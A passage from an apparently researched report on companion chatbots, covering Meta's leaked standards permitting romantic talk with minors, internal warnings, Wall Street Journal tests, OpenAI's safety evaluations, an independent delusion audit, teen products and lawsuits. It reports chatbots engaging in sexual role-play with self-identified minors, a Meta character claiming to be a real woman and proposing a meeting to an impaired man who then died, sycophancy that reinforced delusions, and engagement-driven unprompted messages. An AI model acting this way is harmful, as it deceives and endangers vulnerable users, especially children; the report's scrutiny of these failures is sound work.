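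When a company's rules label flirtation acceptable, the safety score stops counting against it, and the other scores determine whether a chatbot learns to flirt. In an example with invented numbers, a 14-year-old writes something affectionate to a chatbot. A flirtatious reply scores 0.9 for engagement and a friendly change of subject scores 0.5. Engagement has a weight of 0.6 and safety a weight of 0.4. If the rules accept both replies, each scores 1 for safety, and the flirtatious reply wins by 0.94 to 0.70. If the rules reject flirtation with minors, the flirtatious reply scores 0 for safety, and the change of subject wins by 0.70 to 0.54. A rule that only permits flirtation can therefore lead a model to learn it when the company also rewards engagement.

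Teenagers' reactions may contribute to the other scores. In a 2023 letter to Markey, a Meta vice-president wrote that it was "imperative that we also take feedback and build models on data from teens". If teenagers respond warmly to flirtation and the rules allow it, training on their feedback will encourage more flirtation.

Whether the rules prohibit romance or only explicit content also affects how much harm gets through by mistake. For example, a filter might miss 5 per cent of what it should stop. Out of 1,000 conversations with minors that would each begin with romance and turn explicit, it would let 50 turn explicit if it blocked only explicit messages. If it blocked romance as well, 50 would get past the first check and two or three of those would get past the second, assuming the two mistakes are independent. In practice, a conversation that gets past the filter once is more likely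 to get past it again, so the real number would be between three and 50.

Social networks have long had rules about what users may post, and Meta's chatbot standards take a similar form. Evelyn Douek, who studies platform regulation at Stanford Law School, told Horwitz that letting a user post troubling content differs from producing it. An annotator who accepts an offensive answer from Meta's chatbot helps decide what the chatbot will write next.

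### The argument inside Meta in early 2024

Meta staff had objected to romantic chatbots long before the standards became public. The evidence comes from internal emails and messages that New Mexico's lawyers obtained in a lawsuit against the company. The suit, brought by the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accused Meta of failing to protect children from sexual material and sexual propositions. The state later won a jury trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The emails and messages became public on 26 January 2026, and LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a copy of a Reuters report, quotes several of them.

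One dispute was over whether adults should be able to have romantic chatbots that posed as minors. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it, because "it sexualizes minors". In February another employee relayed Mark Zuckerberg's view that adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance.

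The same employee wrote that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers. That would still have allowed romance that was not explicit, and perhaps explicit conversations with older teenagers. The leaked standards made a similar distinction between romance and descriptions of sex, although nothing published shows that their writers took it from him.

According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship". He also wanted adults to be able to have "racier" conversations. The quoted parts of the summary do not show whether he wanted the looser approach to apply to teenagers.

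In March 2024 two Meta employees discussed "Romance AI chatbots" that the company would allow under-18s to use. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversation could become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked in an email, and he predicted a backlash.

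Stone accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents". He argued that even these documents showed Zuckerberg had ordered that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users and that adults be prevented from creating underage chatbots for romance. He is right about both, so the common summary that Zuckerberg blocked limits on sexual chats with minors is too broad. None of the documents cited in the filing is by Zuckerberg, and the message about parental controls is at least second-hand, since its writer was repeating what the group's leaders had said about his decision. The leaders may have overstated his view to win an argument.

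But Stone's published reply did not deny that Meta had refused parental controls. The March messages also undermine his earlier explanation that the passages on romance were a mistake. If staff were building romantic chatbots for teenagers in 2024, a rule allowing romantic talk with teenagers was consistent with that work.

The warnings at Meta were more specific than the Model Behavior team's objection that HH felt slightly off. Sinha, Davis and Clegg held senior posts and put their objections in writing. Their experience suggests that a clear warning is not enough if the person who receives it wants a different product.

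### The Wall Street Journal's tests

The dispute first became public in April 2025, when Horwitz (2025), then at the Wall Street Journal, reported in *Meta’s Digital Companions Will Talk Sex With Users* that staff in several departments thought Meta was not protecting underage users from sexually explicit conversations. According to a passage from the article quoted by Hasnain in *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users*, Zuckerberg pushed a series of decisions to loosen restrictions and make the chatbots "as engaging as possible". Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

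Attorneys general from 28 states quoted more of the staff warnings in a letter to Meta, published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025). Employees had warned that the exception would give minors access to sexual role-play and adults access to sexualised underage characters. They cited research showing that one-sided relationships can turn toxic if they become too intense. One employee wrote that Meta should not be "testing these capabilities on youth whose brains are still not fully developed". Zuckerberg reportedly said, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this".

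NDTV's *Meta Allows Facebook, Instagram AI Chatbots To Have Sex Talks With Children* places Zuckerberg's push for more entertaining companions after a surge in ChatGPT's popularity, driven by a fashion for images in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. That surge is unlikely to be the origin of the policy, because the New Mexico documents show Zuckerberg asking for looser limits in February 2024, about a year before the fashion began.

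The Journal also tested the chatbots and found that Meta AI and user-created characters took part in sexual role-play with testers who had identified themselves as minors, sometimes in the voices of famous actors. Meta had paid for those voices and promised the actors it would not use them for explicit conversations. In one test, the tester asked what would happen if the police arrived, and the chatbot described its character being arrested for statutory rape. The attorneys general took this as a sign that the chatbot was aware of doing wrong. This is weak evidence, because a language model can produce such a scene from the stories it was trained on. The scene does suggest that the model could link the tester's stated age to the law, but its safety training had not made it stop the role-play.

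Meta did not deny the conversations (Nusca, 2025, *Meta changes AI chatbots after report*). It called the tests "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical" (Information Age, *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors*). It nevertheless stopped Meta AI from engaging in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors and made it harder to get explicit content in a celebrity's voice. NDTV reported that in the Journal's later tests, chatbots still often went along with sexual fantasies when the user claimed to be underage.

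These failures have different causes. The standards that Reuters saw forbade explicit descriptions to children, so a chatbot that produced such descriptions under those standards was breaking the rules, and Meta needed better enforcement. The standards allowed romantic conversation, so better enforcement would not have prevented it. Which rules applied during the Journal's tests is less clear, because Meta may have revised the standards between April and August. However, Meta left the permission for romantic conversation in place for more than three months after the Journal's report.

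### Chatbots that send the first message

In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to contact users unprompted. Alignerr, a data-labelling company that helped with the training, called the work Project Omni. According to Alignerr's guidelines, quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project would "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". In one example, a character devoted to films wishes the user a good day, asks whether they have discovered any new soundtracks, and offers recommendations for their next movie night.

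SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) describes the limits on these messages. A chatbot could write only to someone who had sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and it could not write again if the person ignored it. It had to avoid controversial or emotional subjects unless the user had raised them. Human reviewers checked that the messages were friendly, relevant and within the guidelines. Meta used its content standards for the same kind of labelling.

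Meta confirmed the test and defended it by citing these limits, adding that the user always has to start the first conversation. The limits would prevent a stream of unwanted messages, but one well-timed message could still revive a habit, and the five-message rule directs the feature at people who already use a chatbot fairly often. A person who has confided in a companion may also be more likely to answer its message than an ordinary app notification. It is not known whether Meta tested the feature on teenagers or whether it raised retention.

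Project Omni matters to the wider dispute because its training guidelines for contractors named retention as a purpose. Companies often describe a feature's benefits to users and leave outsiders to infer the commercial aim. The feature was separate from the rules on children, however, so the guidelines cannot show why Meta allowed romantic talk with minors.

### How often it happened

The standards show that Meta's rules permitted romantic conversations with children, but not how many children had them. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, called such documents some of the best available evidence of how chatbots can be expected to behave. They are good evidence of what a company will tolerate, but a model may rarely give an answer that its rules allow, or often give one that they forbid.

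Meta has given one figure, telling the Journal that sexual content made up 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000, of the responses that Meta AI and AI Studio, its tool for creating characters, gave to users under 18 over 30 days, according to Dataconomy's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025). The figure doesn't measure how many teenagers received sexual responses. If these were spread evenly, about one in ten of the teenagers who received 500 responses in a month would get at least one. But they probably cluster in role-play, which would mean that fewer teenagers receive them and those who do receive many.

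The average also combines homework questions with companionship. If characters produced 5 per cent of all responses but all of the sexual ones, 0.4 per cent of their responses would be sexual, or one in 250. Both calculations use invented usage figures, because Meta has not published the breakdown. It is also unclear whether Meta counted romantic talk that its rules allowed, or responses to teenagers who had registered as adults.

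The clearest account of how the characters behaved without provocation involves an adult. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old in New Jersey whose thinking had declined after a stroke, exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta itself had created. His first message was the letter "T". In the transcript, he never asked for a romantic role-play, but the chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet her, and he died three days later.

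The standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing a meeting. Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots do these things. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tried the characters and found that they routinely suggested themselves as love interests unless firmly rebuffed, and often proposed meeting in person. This weakens the argument that only people who spend hours manipulating the chatbots see such behaviour. It doesn't show that the characters treated teenagers the same way, because the reporter did not study accounts belonging to minors.

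There is even less evidence about the effect on young users. Markey asked Meta in 2023 whether it had studied the social and emotional impact of chatbots on young users, and he says the company ignored the question.

### Whether engagement was the motive

Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots' design and training told Horwitz that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on increasing engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 meetings, Zuckerberg scolded product managers for being too cautious about releasing companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. The Journal's reporting also suggests that Meta emphasized engagement, as does Meta's research paper on its characters, which gives engagement as the goal of training.

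Other motives may have played a part. The February 2024 meeting summary gives choice and free expression as reasons for looser rules, and those reasons fit the permissions for adults well. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) connects the leaked rules with Meta's effort to answer complaints about "woke AI". That effort might help explain the exception for demeaning statements about race, but it hardly explains the passages on children. Zuckerberg has also argued publicly that most people have fewer friends than they want and that chatbots could complement their social lives.

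Engagement was probably one reason why Meta loosened the limits on its companions as a whole. Employees described this motive to two news organisations, and people are likely to stop using a chatbot that even its maker considers boring. But "boring" could also be a complaint about quality, and no published document gives engagement as the reason for the rule on children. The senators noted in their letter that Meta has strong financial incentives to maximise the time users spend with chatbots, which makes the motive more plausible but doesn't show that anyone acted on it. None of the people who wrote and approved the passage has spoken publicly about their reasons.

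### Restrictions on teenagers since August 2025

In August 2025, after the Reuters report, Meta announced that its chatbots would no longer talk with teenagers about romance or self-harm. In October it adopted the American PG-13 film rating as a guide to what its AI could tell teenagers. The rating warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. According to eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls*, teenagers could use only a limited set of AI characters, focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies.

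That month the company also promised a version of the control its staff had asked for 19 months earlier. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters. The employee who argued unsuccessfully for the control in 2024 had wanted parents to be able to turn "GenAI" off, which may have meant the assistant as well as the characters.

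In January 2026 Meta went further and said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready. The Hans India's *Meta Pauses AI Character Access for Teens Ahead of New Safety Update* reports Meta's explanation that parents wanted more insight and control. The announcement came days before the New Mexico emails became public and shortly before the trial. Meta had handed over those emails and knew what was in them, so the lawsuit may have influenced the timing, but parents' complaints could also have been a reason.

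The suspension covered the characters, but teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. This makes sense if the main danger is a chatbot that plays a friend or lover. However, some of the Journal's tests had involved Meta AI, so teenagers who use it still depend on its training and filters for protection.

For its AI assistant, Meta has concentrated on informing parents. In July 2026 it said it would alert them if their teenager's conversations suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). In October it added parental oversight to the Meta AI app. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents can see the topics their children have asked about but not the conversations. El Destape's *¿Qué le preguntan los jóvenes a la IA?*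 describes a similar tool for Facebook, Messenger and Instagram, which lists topics from the past seven days, such as school, entertainment or mental health.

Showing parents only the topics of conversations is a reasonable compromise with teenagers' privacy, since a teenager who fears a parent will read every word may not ask for help. But parents would have learned little from the topics about the problem in the leaked standards, which was in the chatbot's replies. A parent who saw "mental health" would not know whether the chatbot had recommended a counsellor or encouraged the teenager to confide only in it.

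The tools also reach only families that have set up supervision. A24's *Meta anunció nuevas herramientas para acompañar las experiencias de los adolescentes* reports Meta's claim that the number of supervised American teenagers has more than doubled in a year, but gives no total. In the same announcement, Meta introduced a council of experts on AI and wellbeing, who will receive regular updates on products for teenagers and give feedback. Like OpenAI's council, it is advisory, and nothing in the announcement gives it the power to stop a launch.

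Meta's limits for teenagers all depend on identifying which users are teenagers. In November 2026 the company was extending its age-estimation software for Instagram from the United States, the European Union and Brazil to the rest of the world, according to Engadget's *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts* (2026). If the software estimates that someone is between 13 and 17, Meta moves them into a restricted teen account even if they gave an adult's date of birth. Meta had promised stronger age detection in an August settlement with state attorneys general. Its rules continued to allow its companions to engage in romance with adults. Engadget's report gives no error rate for the software, so it is unclear how many teenagers still have an adult's access to those companions.

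## Changes to tests, metrics and products, and whether they work

On 2 May 2025, four days after it began to withdraw HH, OpenAI published a list of changes to how it approves new models. It has since also changed its training, its tests and the ChatGPT app. Most of the evidence that these changes work comes from OpenAI itself, so it matters how the company took each measurement and whether others could repeat it.

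### OpenAI's launch commitments

OpenAI's main commitment was to formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would act on proxy measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's unease could have stopped HH.

| Commitment of May 2025 | What OpenAI has done since |
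|---|---|
| Block launches over behaviour, even on impressions alone | Unclear. In August 2026 it released a model that had done worse on a self-harm test |
| Give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision | Outsiders cannot check this |
| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process | Partly visible. It said GPT-5 was less sycophantic, but its August 2026 safety report lists no sycophancy test |
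| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Kept for offline tests, with new ones for emotional reliance and mental health |
| Run opt-in "alpha" tests with volunteers | Promised only "in some cases", so a launch without one breaks no promise |
| Announce updates and explain their known limitations | Mostly kept, although it removed GPT-4o without warning in August 2025 |

The August 2026 release is the best test of the first commitment. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card (safety report) for the update, reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7 per cent of the old model's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 90.1 per cent of Sol's, so the rate of violations tripled.

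OpenAI called this decline statistically significant but released Sol. It said experiments with live users had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

As with HH in April 2025, OpenAI released Sol after a favourable live test despite a pre-launch warning. It had a defensible case for doing so, and it published the figure that counted against its decision. The 2026 live test checked for the harm itself, whereas the 2025 test measured whether users liked HH and came back to it. Sol also matched its predecessor on a separate set of self-harm prompts, and in the simulated conversations it did better than the version of GPT-5.5 Instant that OpenAI had released in May.

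OpenAI did not say how large the live test was, so it is unclear whether the test could have detected a rise in rare failures. The company estimated in 2025 that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If each arm of an experiment covered a million messages, about 500 would contain such signs. If the old model mishandled one in 100 of those, it would give five bad answers. Even if the new model gave ten, the difference could easily be chance.

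### Training on clinicians' judgements

OpenAI says it changed how it uses feedback after the rollback. It has not published the weight it gives to user signals, before or after, so outsiders cannot check whether the limit on that weight exists or still applies. Altman's request in December 2025 for "better use of user signals" may have changed the weight again.

OpenAI has published more about a second change, which was to have people other than users judge the chatbot's answers. In 2025, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners wrote ideal answers to mental-health prompts, rated the safety of models' answers and advised the company on its approach. OpenAI also wrote guides that define good and bad answers in sensitive conversations. It used these to train GPT-5 and updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. The company said the update led to 65 to 80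 per cent fewer answers that fell short of the guides.

That range comes from OpenAI's estimates for live traffic. The company also ran automated tests and asked clinicians to compare answers from different models. The table shows the reduction in undesirable answers measured by each method.

| Method | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
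| Live traffic | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Automated tests | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The automated tests gave the most favorable results for mental health and reliance. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built those two tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so low starting scores were partly a result of the design. The company also used the same guides to teach the model and to track its progress, so a high score is stronger evidence that the model learned OpenAI's rules than that those rules help someone in distress.

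The clinicians' ratings are harder to dismiss and show the smallest improvement. Their lower figures are surprising, because GPT-4o should have been an easier model to beat. OpenAI had already said that GPT-5 reduced poor answers in mental-health emergencies by more than 25 per cent compared with GPT-4o. If the October update then removed 65 per cent of what remained, the total reduction from GPT-4o would be about 74 per cent (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found a reduction of 39 per cent.

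Part of the gap may come from disagreement among the clinicians, who gave the same verdict on an answer only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Random rating errors make an improvement look smaller. If each clinician misjudged 15 per cent of answers, two of them would agree about 75 per cent of the time, and a real fall in bad answers from 50 to 13 per cent would look like a fall from 50 to 24 per cent. A 74 per cent reduction would then appear as 52 per cent. The rest of the gap could come from the choice of conversations, since the clinicians rated deliberately difficult ones and live traffic contains easier cases.

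OpenAI set up the network the clinicians belonged to and published the results, but all three methods show a clear improvement. For mental health, 39 per cent is the safer figure to quote for difficult conversations, while 65 per cent is OpenAI's own estimate for actual use.

### How a test for emotional reliance works

To build such a test, OpenAI first sets a policy that defines unhealthy reliance and the answers that would encourage it. It then collects difficult conversations involving such reliance and has the model write the next answer in each. A second language model, the grader, decides whether that answer breaks the policy. The score is the share of answers that comply.

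In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In the answer OpenAI wants, ChatGPT thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what other people give them, and says they deserve connection with others too. It ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. That question could help the user think about their friendships, but it also invites another message, so an answer can evidently satisfy the policy on reliance and still prolong the conversation.

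This kind of score counts only violations, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss feelings. Companies need a second test to catch this over-refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both and added fewer judgemental caveats. OpenAI also cautions that some of the high scores for resisting manipulation from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, may be due to a general tendency to refuse.

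By 2026 OpenAI had added tests in which a language model plays a user and adapts to each of the chatbot's answers, so that problems have time to develop. A grader checks every message from the chatbot. The first three rows below come from these simulated conversations, and the last comes from a separate test of behaviour towards teenagers. Each figure is the percentage that complied with OpenAI's policy.

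| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 | 97.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7 | 98.9 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Self-harm | 81.6 | 96.7 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| Emotional reliance, users under 18 | – | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

OpenAI chose hard cases and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It ran the tests at the models' lowest reasoning setting, which most ChatGPT traffic uses, and without the additional filters that protect the live product.

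Scores above 96 per cent are based on individual messages, so they do not show how many conversations contain a bad answer. With Sol, 3.9 per cent of answers encourage reliance. If each simulated conversation contains 20 answers, the share of conversations affected could range from about 4 per cent, if the bad answers are concentrated in a few conversations, to 78 per cent, if no conversation contains more than one. OpenAI does not say which case is closer to the truth.

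Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three simulated tests. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed later that month and did not differ significantly from their predecessors.

### An independent audit

Researchers outside OpenAI, mostly at Princeton, tested the company's models in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). They adapted an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, grandiose or paranoid beliefs, and pseudoscience, and had another company's model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. They used each opening message with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT app and through the API that developers use, for a total of 56 conversations.

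Two research assistants graded every answer for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and four bad ones, including sycophancy and treating a delusion as true. They rated each instance from 1 to 3 for strength. They could mark several instances in one answer, so a page of praise can count for more than a brief compliment. Each behaviour's score is its total strength divided by the number of turns. If a chatbot flatters the user strongly twice and mildly four times in 20 turns, its sycophancy score is (2 × 3 + 4 × 1) / 20, or 0.5.

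In the app, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 on bad behaviour, which independently supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was an improvement. But GPT-5 showed only slightly more good behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues found that it was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user, so OpenAI seems to have been better at stopping the model from reinforcing delusions than at getting it to disagree.

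Testing through the API gave misleading results for both models. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the app, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved somewhat worse in the app. Most researchers test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, and OpenAI runs its own tests without the product's full safeguards, so neither method necessarily measures what a ChatGPT user sees.

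The audit is small, with 14 conversations for each combination, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. The main results held whichever grader the team used. The researchers used temporary chats so that one conversation wouldn't influence the next, which means the audit didn't test the effects of ChatGPT's memory. The models they tested are older than those in OpenAI's 2026 cards.

A more lasting problem is that an audit can be out of date before anyone reads it, because a company can change a model without changing its name. The same API endpoint produced the opposite behaviour when tested again two months later.

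### Long conversations

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges. In October 2025 it reported that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable on a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because a model was likely to fail. It did not make clear whether this meant 95 per cent of messages or of whole conversations.

Long conversations are harder to judge as well as harder to control. Someone may ask about medication in one message and mention a farewell letter much later, and neither message may look alarming on its own. OpenAI has therefore introduced safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reports that users in its tests had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. This mildly encouraging result suggests that at least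 one safeguard need not make the product less appealing.

The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance, which also develops gradually. Recognising these gradual patterns requires the company to track signs of distress across conversations, which some users won't want.

Even the longer tests are short compared with the reported crises, in which people often talked to ChatGPT for hours a day over weeks. A 20-turn audit can detect a model that endorses a delusion early in a conversation, but a model that passes could still endorse one by turn 500.

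### What the companies say they measure

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared more about whether people got what they came for than about time spent, and that "less time in the product" is often a sign of success. It also said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Another test it offered was whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This is a sensible question to ask before a launch, but it doesn't produce a number that a manager could compare with daily active users.

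The company did not describe the long-term measure. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of user approval. If the measure is a survey some time after the conversation, it could detect regret, but it would probably miss people like those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, who saw nothing to regret.

Anthropic says it refuses to optimise Claude for engagement. That does not rule out training Claude on approval, which carries its own risk, as Anthropic's analysis of its users' ratings showed.

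Outsiders can check statements about how a model behaves by talking to it and comparing what they find with the release notes. They can't check a promise not to optimise for engagement this way, because it concerns the reward signals, the figures on internal dashboards and the results that decided a launch, and users can't tell from a model's flattery which of these produced it. This matters in OpenAI's case because, two months after the August statement, the company set a target of 5 per cent more daily users. The target does not contradict the statement, which mentioned return visits, but it might have surprised users who read only the first half of the statement.

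To verify such a promise, an auditor would need to see the weights on the reward signals, the full A/B test results, and the reasons for each launch decision. The auditor would also have to repeat the audit after each update, since a model's behaviour can change within two months.

### Break reminders, rerouting and trusted contacts

Some remedies change the app rather than the model. In August 2025, ChatGPT began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. In the version OpenAI showed, a pop-up asked whether this was a good time for a break and offered two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither labelled as a way to stop.

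OpenAI's announcements include no figures on whether people who see a pop-up reminder to take a break leave sooner or feel better. The company could easily test this by showing the reminders in a random half of long sessions and comparing the two groups. The people who most need a break may be the quickest to dismiss the reminders.

By October 2025 OpenAI was also rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This can protect people who have chosen an older model, without relying on them to decide to stop. However, a detector for rare events will mostly flag people who are not in danger. If it recognised 90 per cent of messages with signs of suicidal thinking and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of all others, then in a million messages with 500 real cases it would find 450 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless messages. More than 95 per cent of the rerouted messages would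 be false alarms.

False alarms do little harm if the safer model answers just as well, but more if it lectures a novelist who asks about a character's death, or if the user had chosen the other model for its warmth. After the backlash over GPT-5, OpenAI knew that some users notice such a change and resent it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI then made ChatGPT's manner warmer again in the same month that it tightened the safeguards.

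That combination was also a response to competition, since a user who finds ChatGPT cold can move to a companion app within minutes. If vulnerable people are the most likely to move, a safer model could improve OpenAI's figures while leaving those people worse off. No published study has followed users from one chatbot to another in a way that would show whether this happens. The risk gives OpenAI a reason to keep its model pleasant to talk to, but doesn't justify letting it flatter people.

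OpenAI has also announced a way for adult users to name someone who will be notified if the user may need support. Unlike a filter, this brings in a person who knows the user. It won't help people who have nobody to name, and they may be the ones who rely on a chatbot most.

### Products for teenagers

In August 2026, OpenAI gathered most of its protections for minors into one product. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users are placed in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. There, ChatGPT is supposed to avoid romantic language, discourage users from depending on it emotionally, and never suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive notifications in a few high-risk situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder.

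The rule on romance goes further than the limits in Meta's leaked standards. It is also broader than a ban on romantic role-play, because it covers a chatbot telling a lonely teenager that it missed them.

Much of the product is about schoolwork. If a teenager seems to want a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can direct them to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions and works through the problem in steps. This will often take longer than giving the answer, so more time spent is not a sign of harm here.

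*Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) reported the product's launch for the Associated Press. Refusing to say anything about suicide would be a bad way to respond to a teenager who is considering it. OpenAI says its models should instead encourage a teenager in difficulty to contact a parent, teacher, counsellor or other trusted person.

The models' scores on teen-specific tests are uneven. On difficult prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with OpenAI's standards 98.7 per cent of the time on self-harm but only 80.8 per cent on eating disorders. The previous model had scored 63.5 per cent on eating disorders, yet OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the two models. Under an ordinary significance test, a gap that large would be insignificant only if the test set had fewer than about 50 cases. Either the set is very small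 or OpenAI used a stricter method, and in both cases the individual scores should be treated with some caution. Astra later improved on Sol in all six categories, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders.

None of this protects a teenager whom the software mistakes for an adult. Le360's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens* reports that OpenAI combines the age a user gives with signals from their behaviour and account, and chooses the teen version when it is unsure. That should lower the earlier error rate of about 12 per cent for minors, but also put more adults in the teen version.

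Those adults can verify their age to leave it, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), but they have to give OpenAI more personal information to get back the service they had before. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users* says that in September 2025 the company explicitly put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and expected to ask for identification in some countries. That priority is reasonable for a child in danger, but having to attach proof of identity to the account is a real loss of privacy for an adult who discusses an illness or a divorce with ChatGPT.

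In late 2025, Character.AI took the blunter step of banning minors from open-ended chat with its characters. A ban prevents long conversations, so it doesn't depend on the model behaving well after hundreds of messages. It also removes the incentive to keep teenagers talking to a companion, which a filter on romantic language doesn't do.

The ban still depends on identifying minors, and it takes away conversations that some teenagers valued. Those who had grown attached to a character may have felt much as GPT-4o's users did when they lost that model, and some may have moved to an app with fewer safeguards. Researchers would have to follow the teenagers who left to judge whether the ban helped, because Character.AI's own figures would show only that they had gone.

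## Lawsuits and laws aimed at engagement design

OpenAI and Meta choose what to publish about how they tune their chatbots, but a lawsuit can force a company to disclose more, as New Mexico's did with Meta's internal emails. By late November 2026, ten states and dozens of private plaintiffs had sued OpenAI, and many of them alleged that it had designed ChatGPT to keep people talking. The plaintiffs have to make that allegation under older kinds of legal claim, and how much a warning from staff helps them as evidence depends on which claim they bring.

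### What an overruled warning can prove

In California, a plaintiff can win a design-defect claim by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Neither test depends on what the maker knew, so the plaintiff doesn't strictly need an internal warning, though one can help show that a safer design was available. When testers objected to HH in April 2025, for example, OpenAI could have kept the version it was already running. Plaintiffs usually add a negligence claim, which depends on whether a reasonably careful company would have acted the same way. A decision to override experienced testers can be central to that claim.

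In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users. A staff warning is direct evidence of knowledge, but only if it concerns the same danger. A remark that a model "felt" off is weak evidence that the company knew of a risk of suicide or dependence. The concerns that Gretchen Krueger and her colleagues raised in 2020 are much closer to those risks. But a company can often meet its duty to warn by notifying users, without changing how it trains its models.

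A deception claim is based on a difference between what a company told the public and the truth. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) states that an act is deceptive under Florida law if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. A company can therefore break the law with a statement it believes. Internal warnings matter more for the penalty, which can reach $10,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive.

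Florida also prohibits unfair practices, and the unfairness claim comes closest to engagement design. The state has to show that a practice causes substantial injury, that its benefits don't outweigh the injury, and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. The practices Florida lists include offering features that "promote compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use". For adults, who can close the app, it may be hardest to show that the injury was not reasonably avoidable, unless the state shows that the design makes leaving difficult.

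### The private suits in California

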